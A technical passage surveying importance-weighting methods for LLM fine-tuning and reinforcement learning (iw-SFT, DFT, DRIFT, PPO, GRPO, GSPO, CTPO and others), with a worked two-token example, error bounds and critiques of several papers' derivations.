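| iw-SFT | Earlier copy of π / β, smoothed | A higher success rate for π |
| DFT | π(y_t \| s_t) | Reference tokens that π already finds likely |
| Proximal SFT | π / earlier copy of π, for one token | Small changes to each token's probability |
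| DRIFT | e^(R/c) / Z | Responses from β with high rewards |

Qin and Springenberg derive iw-SFT from a lower bound on π's success rate. Let q be any distribution over responses. Since x ≥ 1 + log x for every positive x,

J(π) = E_β[(q/β) × (π/q) × R] ≥ E_β[(q/β) × R × (1 + log π − log q)]

Only the log π term in the bound depends on the model being trained, so raising the bound means fine-tuning on successful responses, each weighted by q/β. If q equals β, every weight is 1 and the method is plain fine-tuning, but the bound gets looser as π moves away from β. If q equals π, the bound equals J(π), and the weighted update is the same policy gradient as with PEAR's whole-response ratio.

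The paper's example has two actions, one that always succeeds and one that succeeds half the time. The data-generating policy β chooses them equally often, so the successful data contain them in a ratio of two to one. A model fine-tuned on these data without weights reproduces that ratio and gets an average reward of 5/6. If the weights are updated as the trained model π changes, the better action gains more weight as it becomes more likely, until the model always chooses it.

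In practice, q is an earlier copy of the model, and Qin and Springenberg smooth or clip the weights to limit the variance. The bound remains valid because the inequality holds for any positive x. For the same reason, any positive weights give a lower bound, even badly chosen ones, so the bound's usefulness depends on how tight it is, and clipping makes it looser.

In their language experiment, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples. They did not have the source's probabilities, so they used their starting model in place of β. All weights therefore start at 1, and a response gains weight if training makes it more likely. The ratio measures how far the model has moved from its starting point rather than how it differs from the source. The printed smoothing formula is also hard to interpret. Read literally, it adds at least 0.02 to the log-weight for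 every token, even before the model has changed. This would multiply the weight of a 1,000-token response by about 500 million before any overall clipping.

The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples and 63.3% with single-token weights. The test has 30 problems, so those gaps equal three problems and one problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored 64.1%, compared with 60.6% for both alternatives.

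DFT addresses a different problem: ordinary fine-tuning can give unlikely responses very large weights. Wu and colleagues write fine-tuning as reinforcement learning in which the model earns a reward only by reproducing the reference response exactly. The gradient then contains a factor of 1/π, which is very large when the response is unlikely. DFT removes this factor by multiplying the loss by π, separately for each token to avoid the numerical problems of a long product.

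Since π ∇ log π = ∇π, DFT maximizes the sum of the reference tokens' probabilities instead of the sum of their log probabilities. Suppose a source chooses between two equally good words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Plain fine-tuning teaches the model those probabilities. If p is the model's probability for the first word, DFT's objective is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when the model always chooses that word. DFT's weight is also proportional to the token ratio for a source that chooses every token with equal probability, so it is the same whether the actual source chose a token deliberately or at random.

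Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% across five mathematics tests before fine-tuning. Training on 100,000 examples raised the average to 18.0% with plain fine-tuning and 31.6% with DFT. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a tighter bound for DFT than for plain fine-tuning but reports instability on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that PEAR outperformed both DFT and Proximal SFT after reinforcement learning.

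Proximal SFT uses the ratio to limit each update. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 28% since the last saved copy of the model, that token stops contributing to the gradient. The saved copy is updated during training, so the model can still change substantially over many small steps. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using long mathematical solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained with Proximal SFT averaged 47.0% on mathematics, compared with 48.0% for plain fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 53.3%, compared with 52.4%. On other subjects it averaged 64.1%, compared with 59.9%, and most of that gap came from a single instruction-following test. Limiting each update can therefore help prepare a model for reinforcement learning, even without correcting for the source of the data.

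DRIFT avoids the product of token ratios altogether. Mu and colleagues start from an objective that rewards success and penalises the KL divergence from β, with c setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution for this objective is

p*(y | x) = β(y | x) × e^(R/c) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by β leaves e^(R/c) / Z, so the weight doesn't depend on any token probabilities and its variance doesn't grow with length. The target is also different. PEAR's ratio compares the current π with β, while DRIFT's compares a fixed, improved version of β with β itself. The data come from the model that training starts from, so there is no mismatch with another source to correct.

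Mu and colleagues apply this to conversations in which a checker tells the model that its answer is wrong and the model tries again, up to five times. Later successes get a lower reward. With c = 0.1, an immediate success gets about 22,000 times the weight of a failure with reward 0, which makes DRIFT close to training on successes alone. But the weights for each prompt average 1, so if every attempt at a prompt fails in the same way, the model trains on those failures at full weight. This is consistent with the objective, which keeps the model near β when the data contain nothing better.

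The derivation applies the weight to every answer in the conversation, but DRIFT trains only on the last one. All earlier answers were wrong, and Mu and colleagues found that including them lowered accuracy. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, DRIFT averaged 60.5% over six tests, compared with 60.2% for a reinforcement learning method that generates new conversations throughout training and 54.9% for unweighted fine-tuning on such conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 55.6%, 56.1% and 50.0%, in the same order. DRIFT can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its initial data, and generating new data partway through training brought a modest further gain.

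*Mind the Gap* (2025) first rewrites the training responses to bring them closer to what π would generate, then uses importance weights to correct the remaining mismatch.

### When the source's probabilities are estimated

PEAR and iw-SFT both need β's probabilities, which are often unavailable. Estimated probabilities can produce better weights than the true ones. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains why, for the task of estimating a score.

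Take the batch aa, aa, ba, bb again, for which β's true probabilities gave an ordinary estimate of 1.32. Counting how often each response occurs gives aa an estimated probability of 0.5, and ba and bb 0.25 each. The weight of aa falls from 2.56 to 0.64 / 0.5 = 1.28, and the estimate becomes

(1.28 + 1.28 + 0.16 + 0) / 4 = 0.68

This is exactly π's score. The batch happened to contain aa too often, and the estimated probabilities corrected for that. Zhou and colleagues show that estimating probabilities this way is equivalent to using a doubly robust estimator whose value model is the average observed reward.

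The disadvantage is more bias in small samples. If a batch doesn't contain aa, the estimate can't exceed 0.04. Over all batches of four, it averages 0.46 instead of 0.68. A batch of 100 responses almost certainly contains both aa and ba, and whenever it does, the estimate is right.

Zhou and colleagues extend the result to longer decision processes. In large samples, conditioning the estimate of β on more of the history reduces the variance of both the whole-response and per-decision estimators, even if β depends only on the current state. It also increases the bias. For estimators based on state frequencies, conditioning on more history increases the variance instead.

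This theory does not cover a stand-in model such as Qwen3-32B. It assumes that β is estimated by fitting a model to the logged responses, and that the fitted model could in principle match β exactly. Qwen3-32B was not trained on those responses, so its probabilities can't correct for the ones that happened to appear too often, and its errors don't shrink as the dataset grows. When stand-ins work well in PEAR, the more likely reason is that heavily clipped weights don't require accurate probabilities.

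Fitting a model to the data is closer to what the theory requires. Qin and Springenberg propose this for cases where β is unknown, and in their robot-control experiments they first trained a policy to imitate the full dataset. This is harder for long responses because almost none occurs twice. If a prompt has only one response in the data, simple counting would give that response a probability of 1, so its weight would be π(y | x), which is practically zero. A neural network can generalise between responses, but if it memorises the training data, it will also give the training responses too much probability and make their weights too small.

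Filtering also matters here because a model fitted only to successful responses estimates β's distribution over successful responses. Using this estimate in whole-response weights is harmless, because it multiplies every weight for a prompt by β's success rate J(β), which cancels the constant in the expected gradient. In suffix weights, it multiplies each weight by Q^β(s_t, y_t), which changes from token to token. The average weight then equals π's chance of success, 0.8 after a and 0.2 after b in the example, and no longer shows how π compares with β.

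## Reinforcement learning with single-token ratios

In reinforcement learning, the behaviour policy β is usually a recent version of the model being trained, so most token ratios start close to 1. Two widely used methods, PPO and GRPO, rely on this. They weight each token by its own ratio ρ_t and ignore the ratios before and after it. This keeps the weights usable on long responses, but training optimises only an approximation to the model's expected reward.

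### Why training reuses rollouts

A model generates a response one token at a time, so extra hardware allows more responses in parallel but doesn't make a single long response finish sooner. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers therefore generate one large batch, split it into N mini-batches and update the model on each in turn. One round of generation then supplies data for N updates, but the responses become somewhat stale as the model changes.

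The ordinary policy gradient does not correct for this. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observed that repeated steps on the same data often ruined the policy by changing it too much. They designed proximal policy optimization (PPO) to take several passes through each batch safely.

### The PPO objective

PPO maximises the average over tokens of

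min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

Here A_t is an estimate of the token's advantage under β. It usually comes from a second network that predicts the expected reward from each prefix. The gradient of ρ_t A_t is ρ_t A_t ∇ log π(y_t | s_t), so the ratio acts as an importance weight on the token's policy gradient. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the minimum selects the more pessimistic of the two products. With ε = 0.2, four cases show the effect:

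| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Kept |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Kept |

Clipping removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the other way, the gradient remains and can reverse the change. Clipping doesn't put a hard limit on how far a probability can move, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can keep pushing a clipped token's probability further from its old value.

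The last case has no upper limit on the weight. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that numerical differences between the two engines can make such a ratio enormous. A token with probability 0.001 in the sampler and 0.9 in the trainer has a ratio of 900, and a negative advantage would then produce a huge gradient from what is only a numerical error. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.)

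Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared several versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average score was −0.39. Clipping averaged 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. A penalty on the KL divergence from β averaged 0.74 at its best setting.

### The GRPO objective

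GRPO needs no value network. For each prompt it samples G responses and compares their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of response i gets the same advantage A_i. GRPO then maximises

(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t min(ρ_i,t A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_i)

where T_i is the length of response i. Some versions use different upper and lower limits, and some add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model.

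For the group aa, aa, ba, bb from the running example, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. The three successes get an advantage of +0.5 and the failure gets −1.5. Both tokens of ba receive +0.5, although π has only a 20% chance of success after opening with b. Dividing by T_i also gives a token in a 100-token response ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage.

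### What the token ratio leaves out

The token ratio corrects for the choice of each token, but not for the prefix before it or the outcome after it. The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* points out that β's action values are too low if π has improved since the rollouts.

Correcting the prefixes would be enough to recover π's true score, even with β's advantages. Let V^β(s) be the expected reward if β continues from s. Choosing a token in text leads to the next state with certainty, so the token's advantage is the change in this value:

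A^β(s_t, y_t) = V^β(s_t+1) − V^β(s_t)

The value after the last token is the reward R. When we add up the advantages over a response, all the intermediate values cancel and leave R − V^β(s_1). Averaging over π's responses gives

J(π) = J(β) + Σ_t E_π[A^β(s_t, y_t)]

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove this identity for general decision processes and credit it to Kakade and Langford. β's advantages suffice because any difference in how π continues shows up in the advantages of the later tokens. With prefix ratios, we can estimate the same sum from β's responses:

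J(π) = J(β) + Σ_t E_β[ρ_1:t A^β(s_t, y_t)]

Replacing each prefix ratio with the token ratio gives the surrogate objective, the easier quantity that training optimises in place of the true score:

L(π) = J(β) + Σ_t E_β[ρ_t A^β(s_t, y_t)]

In the running example, both first tokens have an advantage of zero under β, so only the second token contributes:

| Response | Advantage of second token | Times token ratio | Times prefix ratio |
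|---|---|---|---|
| aa | +0.5 | +0.80 | +1.28 |
| ab | −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| ba | +0.5 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| bb | −0.5 | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The surrogate is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which predicts no improvement over β. Including the prefix ratios adds the missing 0.18 and gives the true score of 0.68. The ratios give more weight to openings with *a*, which raises the score because π tends to repeat the first token and is rewarded for doing so after *a*.

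### Why the surrogate matches the true objective for small changes

Zheng and colleagues reach the surrogate from the whole-response ratio. Write each token ratio as 1 + δ_t, where δ_t is small if the policies are close. Then

w = (1 + δ_1) × … × (1 + δ_T) = 1 + Σ_t δ_t + products of two or more δs

Dropping the products of two or more δs turns the true objective E_β[wR] into E_β[(1 + Σ_t δ_t) R], which equals the surrogate L(π). If each δ is around 0.01, each product of two is around 0.0001. When π = β, the surrogate and the true objective have the same value and the same gradient. Clipping doesn't change this, since every ratio is then 1, which is within the clipping limits.

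The running example is far outside this range. For aa, the whole-response ratio is 2.56 and the approximation is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. For ba, the ratio is 0.16 and the approximation is −0.2, even though a true ratio cannot be negative.

Zheng and colleagues write their objective as E_β[R Σ_t ρ_t], which equals 1.0 in the example. Li, Liu and colleagues show that this objective differs from the advantage form only by a term that doesn't depend on π, so both have the same gradient.

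Han and Hu describe L as a linear approximation to the score when we treat the token probabilities themselves as the variables. In the example there are three such probabilities:

| Probability under π | Slope of the true score at π | Slope of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with a | 0.6 | 0 |
| Repeating a | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Repeating b | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The surrogate's slopes equal the true slopes at β and stay constant as π moves away from β. Going from β to π raises each probability from 0.5 to 0.8, so the predicted change is 0.3 × (0 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The prediction is exact for some other changes. For example, if π chose *a* as the second token with probability 0.8 after either opening, both the surrogate and the true score would be 0.8.

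Han and Hu note that whole-response ratios give unbiased estimates of the gradient of J, while token ratios give unbiased estimates of the gradient of L. In both cases, the observed reward can stand in for the advantage. With token ratios, the average reward after a token is β's action value, which is what L requires. In the example, the token-ratio estimate for the opening therefore converges to 0 as the amount of data grows, although the true slope is 0.6. These results apply to unclipped ratios, and GRPO also divides by length and standard deviation, which changes the objective further.

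### How large the error can be

The dropped products have a compact form. The difference between the true score and the surrogate is

J(π) − L(π) = E_β[R × Σ_t (ρ_1:t−1 − 1)(ρ_t − 1)]

A term is non-zero only if the policies differ both at token t and at an earlier token. Schulman, Levine and colleagues give a similar intuition, in which the two policies generate text from the same random numbers and so usually choose the same token. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement, and the error comes from responses with two or more disagreements.

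Hu and colleagues turn this argument into a bound for FlashREINFORCE:

|J(π) − L(π)| ≤ 2 A_max × (ε_1 + … + ε_T)²

A_max is the largest absolute advantage under β. The total-variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and ε_t is the largest such distance between π and β at position t, over all prefixes. In the running example, A_max is 0.5 and ε_1 and ε_2 are both 0.3, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.36. The actual error is 0.18. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound, 4 A_max Σ_t ε_t × (ε_1 + … + ε_{t−1}), which equals 0.18 here.

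This bound quickly becomes useless as responses get longer, because it squares a sum that grows with length. With rewards between 0 and 1, A_max can be as high as 1, and the bound is then informative only if the distances add up to less than about 0.7. For a response of 4,096 tokens, the distances must average less than about 0.00017 per token.

Li, Liu and colleagues derive several tighter bounds and evaluate them for responses of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token. The reward can't exceed 1, but the classical bound is 1,677 and their best bounds are 8.2, or 4.1 with additional assumptions about total variation. One of those assumptions is a distance of 0.05 between the two distributions over whole responses, which by itself means that the true score can't change by more than 0.05. They say their approach gives the first useful guarantees for long responses,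 but their worked figures don't support that.

We can get a less pessimistic bound from the variance of the ratios. The sum in the error formula averages zero under β, so the error is its covariance with the reward. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If the chi-squared divergence is at most c in every state, this gives

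|J(π) − L(π)| ≤ 0.5 × √[(1 + c)^T − 1 − Tc]

In the running example, c = 0.36 and the bound is again 0.18. With the earlier case of a small mismatch, where χ² = 0.001 and the total-variation distance is about 0.016 per token, the two bounds compare as follows, taking A_max as 1:

| Tokens | Total-variation bound | Variance bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.42 |
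| 10,000 | 50,000 | 74 |

The first bound exceeds 1 after about 45 tokens and the second after about 1,900. At 1,900 tokens, whole-response weights would have an effective share of about 15%. The guarantee for token ratios therefore ends at roughly the length where whole-response weights become too noisy. The actual error may be much smaller, since these bounds assume the worst match between rewards and ratios. The variance bound also depends on χ², which a few extreme ratios can make very large.

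Practical algorithms don't meet the conditions for such guarantees. Schulman, Levine and colleagues found that the penalty their theory recommends would make the steps very small, so their algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average KL divergence from the old policy. PPO replaces that limit with clipping. We therefore need experiments to tell whether the approximation is good enough.

### The Qwen team's experiments on staleness and mismatch

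Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, argue that the surrogate is valid only if both factors of the token ratio, engine mismatch and staleness, stay close to 1. To test this, they trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 4,096 mathematics problems with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They deliberately made the engine mismatch large by using 8-bit numbers in the sampler and 16-bit numbers in the trainer. They evaluated the model on 90 competition problems, with 32 responses to each.

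Their baseline, MiniRL, weights each token's gradient by its full ratio, capped at 5, and by the reward minus the group mean. It applies PPO's clipping rule to the staleness factor alone, with limits of 0.8 and 1.27. The first set of runs made one update per batch, so only the engine mismatch remained:

- MiniRL was the most stable method and reached the highest accuracy.
- Without the token ratio, training collapsed quickly and the model's entropy fell sharply.
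- Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered accuracy.

The collapse without the ratio shows that correcting each token's choice can matter even when no data are stale. The result for length is a separate finding, because dividing by length changes the objective even when the two policies are identical.

To vary staleness, Zheng and colleagues kept the mini-batch at 1,024 responses and made two, four or eight updates per batch. They also tested routing replay, which makes the trainer reuse an earlier choice of sub-networks. One version, R2, reuses the training engine's choices at the old parameters, while the other, R3, reuses the sampler's choices. Both bring the ratios closer to 1, but the model then trains with routing different from its own.

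| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve accuracy |
| 2 | Training needed both clipping and replay, and R2 did better than R3 |
| 4 | Training needed both clipping and replay, and R3 did better than R2 |
| 8 | R3 did better, and R2 could not keep training stable |

These results mostly support the first-order argument, since more staleness required stronger measures to keep the policies close. But the first row shows that ratios closer to 1 don't always help. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the altered routing does more harm than good when there is little staleness to correct. Once training was stable, the runs reached similar peak accuracy at every level of staleness.

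The evidence is indirect because Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy and stability, not the gap between J and L. Training can also collapse for reasons unrelated to that gap, such as a few very large gradients.

### Limiting updates by the change in probability

A ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, which PPO would clip if the advantage were positive, even though the probability changed by only 0.001. A drop from 0.9 to 0.75 changes the probability by 0.15, but the ratio is 0.83, which is within the usual clipping limits.

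*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps ρ_t as the weight but uses an estimate of the distance between the two distributions to decide which gradients to drop. It reports that this method, DPPO, trained more efficiently and stably than GRPO. In a separate comparison, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a small advantage for DPPO, which averaged 49.5% on four mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 49.1% for GRPO.

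### Letting the batch set the limit

A fixed clipping range has to suit both fresh and stale data. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with e, the effective sample size of the token ratios as a share of the tokens in the batch. The method, P3O, weights each token's gradient by min(ρ_t, e) and adds a penalty of (1 − e) times the KL divergence between π and β. If every ratio is 1, e = 1 and the gradient is the same as GRPO's. In the running example, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4 equally often, so e is 1 / 1.36 = 0.74. The weights become 0.74 and 0.4, and the penalty coefficient is 0.26. Unlike PPO's clipping, the cap never removes a token's gradient completely, but it does add bias, including the kind that score centering removes.

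Because e averages over tokens, it doesn't fall as responses get longer. This keeps the updates from shrinking on long responses, but it also means e doesn't show how much mismatch has accumulated. With χ² = 0.001 per token, e is still about 0.999 at 10,000 tokens, where whole-response weights are almost useless.

The clearest benefit came with an 8-bit sampler on Qwen3-8B-Base. GRPO and P3O both peaked at step 16, with training rewards of 0.54 and 0.55. GRPO's reward then fell below 0.1 from step 27, while P3O stayed above 0.49 up to step 35. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, neither method collapsed, and GRPO finished slightly ahead.

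P3O also depended less on tuning. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 its final training reward was 0.51, compared with 0.20, 0.47 and 0.51 for GRPO with clipping ranges of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. But when Fakoor and colleagues sampled this model's responses at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, both methods collapsed. The recorded probabilities didn't include the temperature, so neither the ratios nor e reflected the change. Fakoor and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

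### Treating some tokens as on-policy

Li, Li and colleagues borrow a standard technique, rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. Their method, selective importance sampling (SIS), works as follows:

1. At each position, find M, the largest token ratio of any token in the vocabulary. In practice, SIS checks only the ten most likely tokens under β.
2. Accept the recorded token with probability ρ_t / M.
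3. Give an accepted token a weight of 1, and leave a rejected token with its ratio ρ_t.

With the exact M, accepted tokens follow π's distribution for the given prefix. Li, Li and colleagues incorrectly conclude from this that SIS leaves the gradient estimate unchanged on average. Rejection also changes the distribution of the rejected tokens, so ρ_t is no longer the right weight for them. In the running example, M is 1.6. SIS always accepts a token with ratio 1.6, so its weight is 1. It accepts a token with ratio 0.4 a quarter of the time, so the average weight is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. The correct averages are 1.6 and 0.4, respectively. Discarding the rejected tokens and giving each accepted one a weight of M would give an unbiased estimate of the surrogate's gradient.

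The paper's tighter error bound has a similar fault. It sums |log ρ_t| over rejected tokens only, which implies no error for a response with no rejections. SIS accepts both tokens of aa and gives each a weight of 1, but the whole-response ratio is 2.56. Accepting a token doesn't change the probability of the preceding prefix under π.

SIS nevertheless improved accuracy in most comparisons. On the same four mathematics tests, it raised GRPO's average from 49.1% to 52.6% on Qwen3-8B-Base and from 51.3% to 57.7% on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Since the weights aren't exact, the gains probably come from how SIS changes the size of the updates. On average it pulls each ratio towards 1, which could explain why it also raised accuracy with clipping turned off, from 48.1% to 51.8%. Ignoring the ratios altogether, by setting every weight to 1, gave only 47.3%.

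When clipping is on, SIS also preserves gradients that GRPO would drop. SIS is more likely to accept a token with a higher ratio, and the upper clipping limit no longer applies to an accepted token with a positive advantage. CISPO, which caps the weights but keeps every token's gradient, scored 54.4% in the same comparison, higher than GRPO with SIS. However, Zheng and colleagues warn, based on their own runs without clipping, that keeping all gradients can make training unstable.

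Li, Li and colleagues also varied staleness on Qwen3-8B-Base by making 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch of rollouts. Accuracy fell as the number of updates rose, with or without SIS, but the versions with SIS remained more accurate than their baselines. On the mixture-of-experts model, training collapsed with DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit. SIS and R3 each partly prevented the instability, and using both gave the highest accuracy.

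## Reinforcement learning with prefix and whole-response ratios

Single-token ratios correct for the choice of each token but not for the preceding text having been sampled from β. The exact whole-response ratio corrects for both but becomes unusable on long responses. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several compromises. Some limit or shrink the product of ratios. Others keep the single-token ratios and discard whole responses on which π and β differ too much.

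### Capped and masked whole-response ratios

The simplest compromise keeps the whole-response ratio w and limits it. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, describes two versions in verl, an open-source training library. Both give every token of a response the same weight:

- **Truncation (Seq-TIS)** uses min(w, C), with the cap C typically between 2 and 10.
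- **Masking (Seq-MIS)** uses w if it lies within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

These options build on *When Speed Kills Stability*, a September 2025 article by Liu, Li and colleagues. According to the article, a key cause of unstable training is the common mistake of using the training engine's probabilities as if they were the sampler's.

Only the exact ratio is unbiased, although Li calls truncation unbiased. Masking can add even more bias than truncation, but Li recommends it for severe mismatch, when the responses with the highest ratios are probably garbage. Whether masking helps depends on why a ratio is large. Masking is right if a ratio of 1,000 comes from a numerical error, but it discards the most informative data if the ratio comes from a response that π often generates and β rarely does.

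Both versions also treat long responses differently from short ones. Suppose χ² is 0.001 per token and the log-ratios are roughly normal. A mask with limits of 0.5 and 2 then has the following effect:

| Tokens | Below 0.5 | Kept | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

Li warns that a model trained this way would learn mainly from short answers. For illustration, Li assumes an average token ratio of 1.1, which gives a 100-token response a ratio of about 13,780, above the upper limit. For responses sampled from β, however, the typical ratio shrinks with length, so long responses more often have very small ratios than very large ones. Truncation would keep these long responses but give most of them very small weights.

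The library's settings also determine which mismatch the weight covers. In "decoupled" mode, the weight compares β with π_old, the training engine's policy at the start of the current round of updates, and PPO's clipped token ratio handles the change from π_old to π. A whole-response weight therefore corrects the distribution of histories only to that of π_old. In another mode, the weight compares β with π directly.

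### GSPO's length-normalised ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, takes the T-th root of the whole-response ratio:

s = w^(1/T)

The quantity s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO replaces the token ratio in GRPO's objective with s and clips once per response, so it keeps or drops all the tokens of a response together. Taking the root prevents extreme values, but Zhang, Ye and colleagues point out that s is no longer the correct importance weight. For the two-token responses, s is 1.6 for aa, 0.4 for ba, and 0.8 for ab and bb.

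On long responses, s hardly tells one response from another. Its logarithm is the average of T log-ratios, which in the running example has a mean of −0.223 and a standard deviation of 0.693/√T. Since e^(−0.223) = 0.8, the values gather around 0.8:

| Tokens | s within one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 to 0.81 |

Multiplying every response's gradient by 0.8 only changes the size of the step. A typical 100-token response from π would have s = 1.21, about 1.5 times the value for a typical response from β, whereas the exact weights of the two responses would differ by a factor of about 10¹⁸.

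Most of GSPO's effect must therefore come from clipping, and its clipping limits are very narrow. Lei and colleagues used limits of 0.998 and 1.002, and Yu and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. For 1,000-token responses with χ² = 0.001 per token, the logarithm of s has a mean of −0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The narrower limits would then remove the gradient of about 18% of responses with a positive advantage and 58% of those with a negative one. The remaining responses would have almost equal weights, so GSPO would work more like a filter on average drift than like an importance weight.

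Li's library also offers such a filter separately. It accepts a response if s lies between limits such as 0.999 and 1.001, and applies no whole-response weight. Hu and colleagues tried these limits in earlier runs, where the filter rejected up to 99% of the data and training collapsed. A rejection rate this high is expected once the KL divergence from β to π is well above 0.001 per token, because s then falls below 0.999 for nearly every long response.

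The geometric mean can also hide mismatch, because ratios above and below 1 cancel. If half the token ratios are 2 and half are 0.5, s is exactly 1. Li describes an alternative that averages ρ_t − log ρ_t − 1 over the response. No term in this average is negative, so the terms cannot cancel, and the average for that response is 0.25.

### CTPO's prefix ratio

Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO), which Zhang, Ye and colleagues published in May 2026, weights each token by its prefix ratio. It maximises the average over tokens of

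min(ρ_1:t A, clip(ρ_1:t, e^(−0.025√t), e^(0.05√t)) A)

where A is GRPO's advantage for the whole response. The limits widen with √t because the log prefix ratio spreads out at that rate. They are 0.98 and 1.05 at the first token, 0.78 and 1.65 at token 100, and 0.11 and 88 at token 8,000. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, they clipped about 5–10% of tokens at every position.

The paper claims that the prefix ratio gives an unbiased gradient. As noted earlier, this requires the advantage under π at each token, while training uses the final reward of a response that β completed. With the reward R in place of the advantage, each term averages to

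E_β[ρ_1:t R ∇ log π(y_t | s_t)] = E_π[Q^β(s_t, y_t) ∇ log π(y_t | s_t)]

The histories and the token choices now follow π, but the outcomes still follow β.

The table shows how this affects the gradient in the running example. It gives the expected slope for each of π's three probabilities, using the reward minus 0.5 as the advantage and treating every weight as a constant. It leaves out clipping and GSPO's division by length.

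| Weight | Opening with a | Repeating a | Repeating b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact whole-response ratio | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Whole-response ratio, capped at 2 | 0.51 | 0.71 | −0.20 |
| Whole-response ratio, masked above 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| GSPO's geometric mean | 0.38 | 0.75 | −0.38 |
| Prefix ratio | 0 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Token ratio | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The prefix ratio gives the correct slopes for the second token, because nothing follows it, but it gives the first token no signal. Every weight that does give the first token a signal includes the second token's ratio.

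The proof also differentiates only the probability of token t in the term for that token. In the printed objective, that term contains ρ_1:t, which includes the probabilities of all tokens up to t, so its gradient involves all of them. Without clipping, and ignoring the baseline, the term is the expected reward when the first t tokens are sampled from π and the rest from β. In the example, this is 0.5 for t = 1 and 0.68 for t = 2. The opening's slope is the average of the two terms' slopes, 0 and 0.6, which is 0.3, so the printed objective recovers some of the missing signal.

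However, this version introduces another bias by counting early tokens more, even when π and β are identical, because the first token contributes to all T terms and the last to only one. If the code treats the ratio as a constant, the update has the same form as in the proof, and the opening of the response again gets no signal.

Replacing A with β's advantage at each token would fix the objective. By the identity behind the surrogate objective, the sum of ρ_1:t A^β(s_t, y_t) equals J(π) − J(β) on average, so its full gradient is, on average, exactly the gradient of J(π). A value network trained on β's responses could estimate A^β, but CTPO deliberately avoids training one.

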